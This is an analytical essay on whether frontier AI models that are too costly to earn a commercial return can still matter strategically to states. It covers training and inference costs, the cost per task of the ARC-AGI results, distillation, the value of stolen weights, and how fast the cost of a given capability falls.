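# The strategic value of expensive frontier AI models compared with their commercial returns

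## What makes a frontier model expensive, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of today's are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, calculate, program and operate other software. Private companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with DeepSeek and other Chinese firms as rivals. Training and running such a model both require many GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, and the companies hope to recover the cost from customers. Governments have a different interest in these models. The skills a model uses to repair a company's software also let it look for weaknesses in a foreign ministry's systems, and a state may value that ability whether or not it makes anyone a profit.

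A developer pays the training cost once, to create the model, and the inference cost each time the model is used. Leaving the model idle does not recover the training cost, so the decision to run it on one more task depends only on the inference cost. Either cost can be high while the other is low. For example, a model that was cheap to train can be very expensive to run on hard problems.

### What a training figure covers

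The best-known training cost in the field is $5.576 million, for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. V3 is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it. A month later, the company released a related model, R1. Within days, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Commentators compared the $5.576 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms were spending.

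The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at about $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle at once took 119,000, and post-training, which shapes the raw model into a useful assistant, took 5,000.

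Many accounts describe this as the cost of the final pretraining run alone. Allen (2025) did so in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a US House committee, and added that the sum left out post-training. That is slightly wrong, since DeepSeek's breakdown includes about $10,000 for post-training. But pretraining makes up about 96% of the total, and Allen is right that the figure is incomplete. DeepSeek itself noted that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of creating the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

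Within those limits, the number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to V3's size and training data and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. But people have misused the number. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher quoted by CSIS, calls the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost", though a good measure of how efficiently a developer uses its chips.

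The rest of the cost is easier to estimate for companies that have disclosed more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being much smaller Chinese firms. The remainder went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. If V3's final run had a share in that range, the research computing behind it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover a whole company's work over a year and DeepSeek has not disclosed its own.

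Chips and staff are additional costs. Allen cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers. That hardware serves many projects over several years, so charging all of it to V3 would be as misleading as charging none. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) amortizes the hardware, counting only the part of its value that a model's development uses up. For the models it examined in most depth, hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff (including their shares in the company) 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Pricing the same training runs at cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average, so a government that has to rent chips would face a higher cost for the same run than a developer that owns them.

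Published figures also cover different stages of the work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists MiniMax's M1 at $0.53 million, a tenth of V3's figure, but that sum covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on top of an existing model. The guide also reports that Apertus, a Swiss model built from scratch, took about 6 million GPU-hours. One version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, took roughly 76,000 because its makers started from Meta's open-weight Llama. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two cost about $12 million and $150,000. A state can adapt another developer's model for a small fraction of what it costs to build one from scratch, but the result won't be a frontier model.

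The best estimates in 2026 put the cost of the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in the research group Epoch AI's database and finds that it grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. These estimates are amortized and cover only final runs. They are highly uncertain, and the leading companies publish little that would narrow the range. If a final run still accounts for about a tenth of research computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the work behind such a model costs billions. Epoch AI earlier projected that the largest single runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

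Company budgets are larger still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion before it opens and $0.9 billion a year to run. Better methods have not made frontier models cheap. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that companies put every gain in efficiency into training smarter models because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them.

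### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Most people who use a frontier model pay for tokens rather than directly for training. OpenAI defines tokens as the small units of information that its models process and generate. A token of text is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Customers pay one rate for the tokens they send (input) and another for the tokens the model produces (output). The list prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list.

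| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Prices like these can be well above the seller's cost of producing a million tokens or, where a company is trying to gain market share, below it. That cost depends on the seller's chips, its electricity and how busy it keeps the chips, and companies rarely disclose it. Prices also vary for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5 at $25 at the standard rate, $12.50 in batch processing, for customers who can wait, and $27.50 if the computation has to stay in the United States. OpenAI adds 10% for the version of its service that meets US government security rules. A public agency that buys through these channels therefore pays about the same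 as a bank, and it helps cover the hundreds of millions spent on training only through whatever margin the seller can charge.

A low token price still does not make a task cheap. Models fail, and a buyer who needs a correct result pays for the failures too. Cost per task is the full running cost of one completed task, failed attempts included. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give this a formal basis. If C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds, then a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average, and the expected cost of a success is C/R. Written out in full:

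cost per task = tokens per attempt × price per token × average number of attempts

Suppose that a buyer wants a difficult piece of software repaired and can choose between two models. The figures here are hypothetical.

| | Model with cheap tokens | Model with dear tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $40 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $20 |
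| Chance of success | 2% | 50% |
| Average number of attempts | 50 | 2 |
| Cost per task | $100 | $40 |

One model's tokens cost forty times as much as the other's, but it does the job for less than half the money. If someone has to check each attempt, at $1 a check, the gap widens to $42 against $150 for the model with cheaper tokens. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in practice. A model may make the same mistake on every attempt, and if R is zero, the cost per task is infinite however cheap the tokens are.

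Erol and colleagues found the same pattern in real models from 2024 and early 2025. For each problem, they calculated the cost of a correct answer using either the model or a human expert, whichever was cheaper. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, that cost averaged $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, whose tokens are very cheap, and $2.85 with o1, whose tokens cost far more. For adding two-digit numbers, however, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest small model. How expensive a model is therefore depends on the task, and the most capable model tends to be the economical choice where weaker ones keep failing.

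Even very cheap tokens can add up to a substantial bill when a project uses enough of them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) itemises the costs of a month in which a research group used AI agents to improve a "virtual cell", a computer model of how living cells behave. The agents used 75.1 billion DeepSeek tokens. All but 1.41 billion of these were cached, meaning that the model had already processed the same text and the provider charged much less to read it again. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3,225 at list price, or about four cents per million tokens, out of a project total of $7,703. Most of the rest was GPU time. At Fable 5.2's list prices, the same tokens would have cost about $26,000, even if every uncached token were charged at the input rate, which is lower than the output rate. List prices alone can't show whether that would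 have been worse value, because a stronger model might have needed far fewer tokens or reached a better result.

Developers can also deliberately increase the cost of running a model to get better answers. This practice, called inference scaling, uses more computation on each task, for instance by letting the model reason longer or try many solutions. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much the buyer will spend.

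### Value to a buyer and value to a state

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a result, and it can't exceed the cost of the cheapest other way to get that result. If a human engineer would make the repair in the example above for $30, no buyer will pay for either model, even though both can do the work. If nobody else can make the repair, the buyer will pay up to what it is worth to them. Whether a model seems expensive therefore depends largely on the alternatives, which differ between buyers. For example, a company can hire an engineer to inspect its own code, but an intelligence service that wants to read a rival's messages may have nobody it can hire to do so.

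Commercial return is the revenue that a company can capture from a model, compared with what it spent. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and its computing bill that quarter was nearly $10 billion, before salaries and other costs. Commercial return excludes externalities, which are benefits or harms that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price. If a model finds a flaw in software that a million hospitals and banks use, one customer may pay for the search while all of them become safer. The developer's accounts also leave out the harm done if the model helps a criminal exploit the flaw.

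National security value is the worth of a result to a state's safety and power, whether or not anyone could sell it. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, divides the American interest into three parts: gaining the benefits of powerful AI while limiting its misuse, keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and holding a geopolitical advantage in developing and spreading the technology. Companies don't report any of these to shareholders. The three can also conflict, since a race for advantage may lead developers to neglect misuse and control. Some of this value is relative advantage, which comes from being ahead of a rival and disappears when the rival catches up. Unlike a customer who buys a translation, who usually loses nothing when a competitor can buy one too, a state that can break into a rival's networks may lose most of the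 benefit once the rival can do the same.

Competitiveness is the ability of a country's firms and industries to hold markets and productivity against foreign rivals. It partly overlaps with security. CNAS warns that if America's competitors won a large share of the world AI market, other countries could come to depend on them, which would give those competitors economic leverage. But thousands of routine uses of a cheap model in factories and offices can also make a country more competitive without posing a military threat to others.

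Strategic importance means the power to change what states can do to each other or must fear from each other. High revenue or technical brilliance is not enough. A profitable shopping assistant has little strategic importance, and the same is true of a model that solves a famous puzzle at vast expense if no state can do anything new as a result.

A frontier model can be too expensive in two ways. Its cost per task may exceed what customers would pay, or customers may gladly use it without ever bringing in enough revenue to repay its training. In both cases the company earns no commercial return, but that alone does not determine what a government could do with the model or what it would pay for it. The question is whether a frontier model lacks strategic importance if no company can earn a commercial return on it. If this is meant as a strict rule, a single unprofitable model that changed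 what one state could do to another would refute it. A rule of thumb could survive such a case, provided that few tasks are worth the expense to a state but not to a company, or that even states cannot afford enough of those tasks to be useful.

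## The argument that high cost limits strategic importance

The idea that an uneconomic model is strategically unimportant rests on three claims:

1. Nobody will buy a model that costs more per task than a human or a cheaper tool.
2. A model that nobody buys will not come into wide use.
3. A model that is not in wide use does not shift power between states.

If all three are true, a model that is too expensive for the market has no strategic importance. The argument has some historical support, since railways, steel and motor vehicles changed what armies could do largely because countries had them in huge quantities. But it concerns only the cost of running a model, so it does not apply to a model that sells well without recovering its training cost.

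### How inference scaling makes a task expensive

Inference scaling can raise the cost of a task far above what a person would be paid to do it. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many separate attempts and choose one by a vote among them or with the help of a second model. The model can also repeatedly test a draft answer and correct its errors. Each method uses more tokens, and the buyer pays for all of them.

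Repeated attempts are the easiest to quantify. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 1,000. The buyer still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for software that either passes or fails its tests, but hard for a political forecast. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord expects extra inference to help most where someone can check a solution objectively, and on work that takes people a long time.

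An earlier version of Ord's analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference with extra pretraining:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times as much inference (two orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much pretraining (1.4 orders of magnitude). This rule has a limit, because performance often reaches a plateau where more computation brings no further gain.

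### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

The best-known case of expensive inference is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried it on puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid with every square correct. The designers wanted puzzles that were easy for people and hard for software. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored 5%.

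ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores on 100 puzzles at two settings. At the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. At the more expensive one, it made 1,024 attempts at each, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the tested version on some of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different model.

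OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so the cost of these runs depended on the price ARC Prize assumed. It first estimated about $20 a task for the cheaper setting. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded a bill of $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying such figures by 172 gives roughly $3,000 a task for the costly setting. ARC Prize later repriced the same runs twice. In March 2025 it used the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, and estimates for the costly setting rose to as much as $30,000 a task. In December 2025 it used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $26 a task in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the costly one. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

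At the latest prices, moving from the cheaper setting to the more expensive one added about $453,000 to the bill for 100 puzzles and solved about twelve more of them, or about $38,000 for each extra solution. The argument from cost was right on this task, because no customer would pay that much for an answer a person could supply for a few dollars, and completing coloured grids gave no government power over another.

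However, ARC suits this argument unusually well because its designers chose puzzles that ordinary people can solve, so there was always a cheap human alternative. When nobody has been able to solve a problem, there is no $5 human answer to compare with the model's answer.

The price also fell. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on the same test up to February 2026, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives figures for a publicly downloadable Chinese model from July 2026.

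| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, costly setting | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Scoring slightly above o3's costly setting now costs two cents a task. The cost per task fell about 390-fold from o3 to GPT-5.2, but Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that fall to fewer parallel attempts, so it is weak evidence about the price of computation. High scores are also becoming cheaper on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best entry under the strict hardware limits of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%, while *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 on the public leaderboard from an open-source model running for twelve hours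 on four modest GPUs. An argument based on a model's cost per task can therefore go out of date within a year or two.

### When buyers reject an expensive model

The claim that nobody buys a model that costs more than the alternatives is almost self-evident if the alternatives do the same work. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By mid-November, its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra on a broad set of tests at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A customer whose work resembles those tests has little reason to keep paying for Astra.

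An employer's decision to use a model also depends on how well it works. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer who needs that standard will turn down a model that falls short, whatever its price.

A model that seems expensive at each step can also cost less for the whole job. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares runs at different levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, a run with no extra reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while a run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. This is probably because a model that reasons more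 before each move needs fewer moves.

The most serious difficulty with this argument is that a model can be too expensive for most tasks and still find buyers for a few. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and that this will become more common as models improve. They therefore built their test, GDPx, around the fields where they think the strongest models are worth most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance and law. Several of these fields bear directly on national power. The best models still do poorly on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, although safety filters that block some requests lower its score. So buyers may well reject an expensive model for most office work, but that is little evidence of its value to a chip designer or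 a cyber command.

### Use without a sale

A model that fails to sell usually stays out of wide use. The main exception is use by its developer, which can still run it internally. Ord describes a process, iterated distillation and amplification, that would make this internal use important. A company lets a model use a great deal of inference on each problem, trains a new model to give the same answers with much less, and then repeats the cycle with the new model. Customers get the expensive model's abilities through a cheaper successor, even if the expensive model is never sold.

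DeepMind used this process for the board game Go. Its AlphaGo Zero improved by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, searching thousands of possible continuations before each move. It ended with a rating of 5,185 on the scale used to rank players, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, the trained network still rated 3,055, which is professional strength, because it had learned from the searches to choose strong moves directly.

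Ord doubts whether the process will work as well for language models as for Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. It may plateau quickly or work only in mathematics and programming. He nonetheless cites suggestions that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. He also points out that a company could make its best models much more intelligent in this way without outsiders knowing. A lack of customers is therefore weak evidence that an expensive model will have no wide effect.

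Users can also bypass the market with open-weight models, which they can run without buying anything from the developer. They still have to pay for chips and electricity, so a high inference cost limits them too. Likewise, a government that runs a model on its own machines can ignore the commercial price, but the chips running the model aren't available for other work.

### Why expensive inference reduces a model's impact

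Ord gives the best published reasons for thinking that expensive models will matter less, although he does not claim they are strategically unimportant. He considers a future in which the underlying models improve slowly, or stay at about the level of GPT-5, and most progress comes from spending more on each task. He presents this as a simplified case, and expects companies in practice to use extra inference during training as well.

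His analysis begins with the number of chips needed to train a frontier model, which is large enough that the same chips can run a huge number of copies once training ends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the number of copies in the millions. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A company that could have run two million copies would be limited to the equivalent of 20,000, or could run all two million at a hundredth of the speed and get the same amount of work done each day.

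Expensive inference could also delay the rapid expansion of human-level AI. If progress had continued to come from pretraining, a human-level system might well have cost much less than human labour from the start. Its owner could have made a large profit immediately and bought more chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord sees some benefit in this delay, because policymakers could watch demonstrations and safety researchers could study the systems before they transformed society.

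Ord's third conclusion is that high inference costs would make a model's weights, or parameters, less valuable. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost but still has to pay for inference, so the theft saves little if inference makes up most of the total. Weights that developers give away are likewise less useful if the model is expensive to run than if it does equally good work cheaply. Ord therefore concludes that open-weight models would become "less strategically important overall".

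This supports the view that a model must be cheap enough for wide use before it can change much. But Ord also expects export controls on chips and the monitoring of large data centres to become less effective, because companies can spread inference across many smaller data centres, whereas training benefits from having its chips in one place. Rules that identify dangerous models by the computation used in training could also miss some. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ falls below it, but with 10,000 times the usual inference it might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A regulator who ignored that model because it was too expensive for ordinary customers could overlook what it does for someone willing to pay.

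### An actor that needs only a few tasks

Ord makes an exception for people who steal a model but don't want to use it at scale, and who need high performance on only a few tasks. In that case, inference scaling can increase the danger. His example is someone seeking information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. With enough inference, more of the world's models become good enough for that purpose.

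This exception contradicts the claim that a model has to be widely used to shift power. Suppose a country's chips can complete a million ordinary tasks a day. If each task requires 100,000 times as much inference, they can complete only ten. That is too few for a business with a million customers, but a government with ten questions could have them all answered in a day. If one answer changed what the government could do to a rival, the model would be strategically important with a single user. The total cost can also be modest. At o3's costly setting, a million tasks would have cost $4.56 billion, but ARC Prize's hundred tasks cost $456,000.

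Paying high inference costs may even be the sensible choice for an actor like this. Take a hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train and ten cents a task to run. By Ord's rule of thumb, its owner could get roughly the same improvement by using 100 times the inference, at $10 a task, or by training a new model with 25 times the computation, for $2.5 billion. If the new model also ran at ten cents a task, training it would be cheaper only for an owner with more than about 250 million tasks. A larger model would cost more to run, so the break-even number would be higher. An owner with a thousand tasks would spend only $10,000 on inference, so a price per task that drives away the mass market would hardly matter to it.

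One task can also have a very wide effect. An expensive model might be used once to improve the design of a chip, after which a factory makes millions of the improved chips without running the model again. The argument from cost doesn't distinguish between how much a model is used and how widely its results are used.

Money cannot always buy the result, however. Even with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, o3 failed about 9% of ARC's public set, including some puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as a model's thinking time increases. In the earlier version of his analysis, Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, but adds that developers are quickly finding ways to delay such plateaus. The actor also needs some way to tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but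 wrong, and a false lead about a weapon or an enemy's plans may take months to expose. Ord's exception shows that narrow use can be enough to shift power. How often it is enough depends on how many important problems a model can solve only at a high price.

### Training cost and scarcity

High training costs limit who can build a model more than who can use it. A developer pays for training only once, so a model that cost $1 billion to train can be as cheap to use as one that cost $10 million.

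High cost can make a model more important strategically. If every country could train an equally good one, none would gain an advantage by doing so. If the work behind a frontier model costs billions, only a few companies and governments can attempt it, and whoever succeeds may have an ability that rivals can't match for some time. The training cost that a company wants to recover from customers may therefore help a state with access to the model by keeping rivals out.

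Scarcity has no value by itself, so a billion-dollar model gives its owner no advantage if it performs no better than a free one. A better model's advantage also disappears if the developer publishes the weights or a rival steals them, because copying even an expensive model costs almost nothing. The earlier version of Ord's analysis values stolen weights at the training cost the thief avoids. It estimates that this cost falls about fourfold each year for a model of fixed ability, so the barrier to rivals also falls unless the leader keeps training better models.

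The value of stolen weights also depends on how many tasks the thief wants to run. The hypothetical model described earlier cost $100 million to train and needs $10 of inference per task. A thief who wants a billion tasks has to spend $10 billion on inference, so stealing the weights saves only about 1% of the total. A thief who wants a thousand tasks spends $10,000 and avoids practically the whole cost. Ord's conclusion that stolen weights lose value under inference scaling is therefore sound for anyone who wants to compete with the developer at scale, but it applies much less to an intelligence agency with a short list of targets.

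### The version of the argument that survives

High cost does not always limit a model's strategic importance. Buyers reject expensive models for tasks that have cheaper alternatives, but a state may need a model for a task that has none. Developers can also use an unsold model to train a cheaper one. Even if a model has only one user, a few of its results can change what one state can do to another.

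A narrower version of the argument is convincing. While a model's cost per task remains high, it will have little strategic importance for any purpose that needs a very large number of tasks, such as raising productivity across an economy or reading everything an intelligence service collects. This limit applies to governments as well as companies, because a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task can complete only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. An expensive model also adds little if the state has a cheaper way to get the same result. For example, people could complete coloured-grid puzzles for $5 each in 2024, so a ministry or company that needed them completed should have hired people.

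This version of the argument does not apply to a model that was expensive only to train. Whether it applies to a model that is expensive to run depends on what the model is used for. The same system could be useless to a tax office with 50 million returns to check but decisive for a weapons laboratory stuck on one problem.

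## How fast costs fall and what early access is worth

An expensive model may not stay expensive for long. Matching o3's costly setting on the ARC puzzles cost $4,560 a task in December 2024 and two cents in July 2026. If other tasks follow the same path, a high price delays wide use by a year or two but does not prevent it. Falling costs also weaken the case for paying early, since a rival can wait and get the same ability for a small fraction of the price. The value of early access therefore depends on how long the rival has to wait and what the leader can do in the meantime.

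### The falling price of a fixed ability

One set of puzzles is a poor basis for a general rate, particularly when much of the fall in cost came from making fewer repeated attempts. In 2025 Epoch AI used about three years of prices to estimate the rate on six benchmarks, or standard tests. For each test, it took the score of a well-known older model and tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest models that could match it. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. The fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score on these questions is a 40-fold fall in price each year. Across all the tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI doubted that they would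 persist.

The fall in price per token overstates the fall in cost per task, because newer models often use many more tokens to reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, it estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

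| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Of the three tests, the software one is closest to work that a security agency would pay for, but its figure rests on only 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include no fall in cost. The rate also depends heavily on the level of ability. On the science questions, the cost of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. New abilities seem to become cheap quickly, while older ones are already cheap and have less room to become cheaper.

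Some of the decline comes from sellers accepting thinner margins, which doesn't help a government that runs a model on its own chips. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any provider can offer them. Prices for those models fell a little under fivefold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly threefold a year for better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the threefold estimate in its forecasts, with the caveat that it rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

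More recent data support the lower end of the range. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks weekly list prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and adjusts them for capability, speed and other features. The adjusted price falls 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. The average price buyers pay falls only 17% a year, because they move to newer, better models and get most of the gain as capability rather than lower prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also finds slow declines within each tier, with token prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

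*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also finds that developers rarely cut a model's price after release. Capability gets cheaper when somebody releases a new model that does the same work for less. A rival who can't afford today's best model is therefore waiting for another developer to release a cheaper equivalent, and the price of that capability may stay the same for months and then drop suddenly.

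The evidence best supports a threefold to twelvefold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability. The 40-fold rate is real, but it describes the price of tokens at one level of performance on one test.

### Why the best results still cost more each year

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on their three tests, but the estimate is rough because very few models set a record in that time.

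The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of beating the highest score rises. Suppose that the price of computation for a given result falls tenfold in a year, but beating the record takes 100 times as much computation as setting it did. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old one now costs a tenth of what it did.

The share of progress that depends on spending varies by subject. On the science questions, scores at a constant cost improved at about half the overall rate, so higher spending accounts for a large share of the gains. In mathematics and software repair, the best scores rose only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than they would have at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it can improve a model's answers without making each one more expensive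 to produce.

Any particular AI ability is expensive only temporarily, but the frontier has stayed expensive. Many consumers can still use the best available models, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that access may narrow to a few organisations with large budgets if the cost of frontier results keeps rising faster than prices fall.

### Why the richest actors can stay ahead

Falling costs help rich and poor actors at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest account of how this works. Their model covers training costs, but the same reasoning applies to inference. It can be written as

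p = f(i)

where p is the performance of a model, i is the money invested in computation, and f is efficiency. Efficiency combines the amount of computation a dollar buys with the performance that developers get out of it, and it improves every year.

The investment needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls over time, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment produces better performance over time. The actor that spends the most can therefore reach performance that nobody has had before.

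They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, who each keep their spending constant. At first none of them can train a model with a particular new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, and the order of the three has not changed.

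In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. A performance ceiling narrows it. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves results on that task and everyone else catches up. The same is happening on ARC-AGI-1, where very cheap models now score almost as well as the best. A state that pays for a lead in a task with a low ceiling will lose that lead permanently once others reach the ceiling.

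A small lead in performance can be very valuable when a task has no apparent limit on performance and the contest is zero-sum. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, in which a slightly faster program takes all the profit. A contest between an attacker and a defender in a computer network can be similar.

### How long the exclusive period lasts

The exclusive period is the time during which only the richest buyers can afford a given capability. Suppose that a leader can spend at most B dollars on a task, and that a new capability has just come within its reach, so the task costs B. The cost then falls by a factor of k each year, and after t years it is B/kᵗ. A rival can spend only 1/r as much as the leader, which is B/r. The rival gets the capability when

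B/kᵗ = B/r, which means that kᵗ = r

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the lead:

exclusive period = ln r / ln k years

If the rival can spend a hundredth as much and costs fall tenfold a year, the lead lasts two years. If they fall 40-fold a year, it lasts about 15 months. The table gives the lead in months for other values.

| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Rival can spend 1/10 | Rival can spend 1/100 | Rival can spend 1/1,000 |
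|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| 5-fold | 17 | 34 | 52 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 40-fold | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of r, increasing an already large spending advantage over a rival adds little to the lead. At k = 10, doubling r from 100 to 200 adds less than four months. The rate at which costs fall matters more, and nobody knows it precisely. Across the confidence interval for that rate on science questions, the lead over a rival with a hundredth of the budget ranges from 1.9 to 5.1 years.

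One assumption behind these numbers is that the capability initially costs exactly what the leader can afford, but many capabilities cost much less than that from the start. If the task costs C and the rival can spend b, the lead is ln(C/b) / ln k, which doesn't depend on the leader's wealth. At k = 10, a task that costs $10,000 gives a one-year lead over a rival who can spend $1,000 and no lead over one who can spend $10,000.

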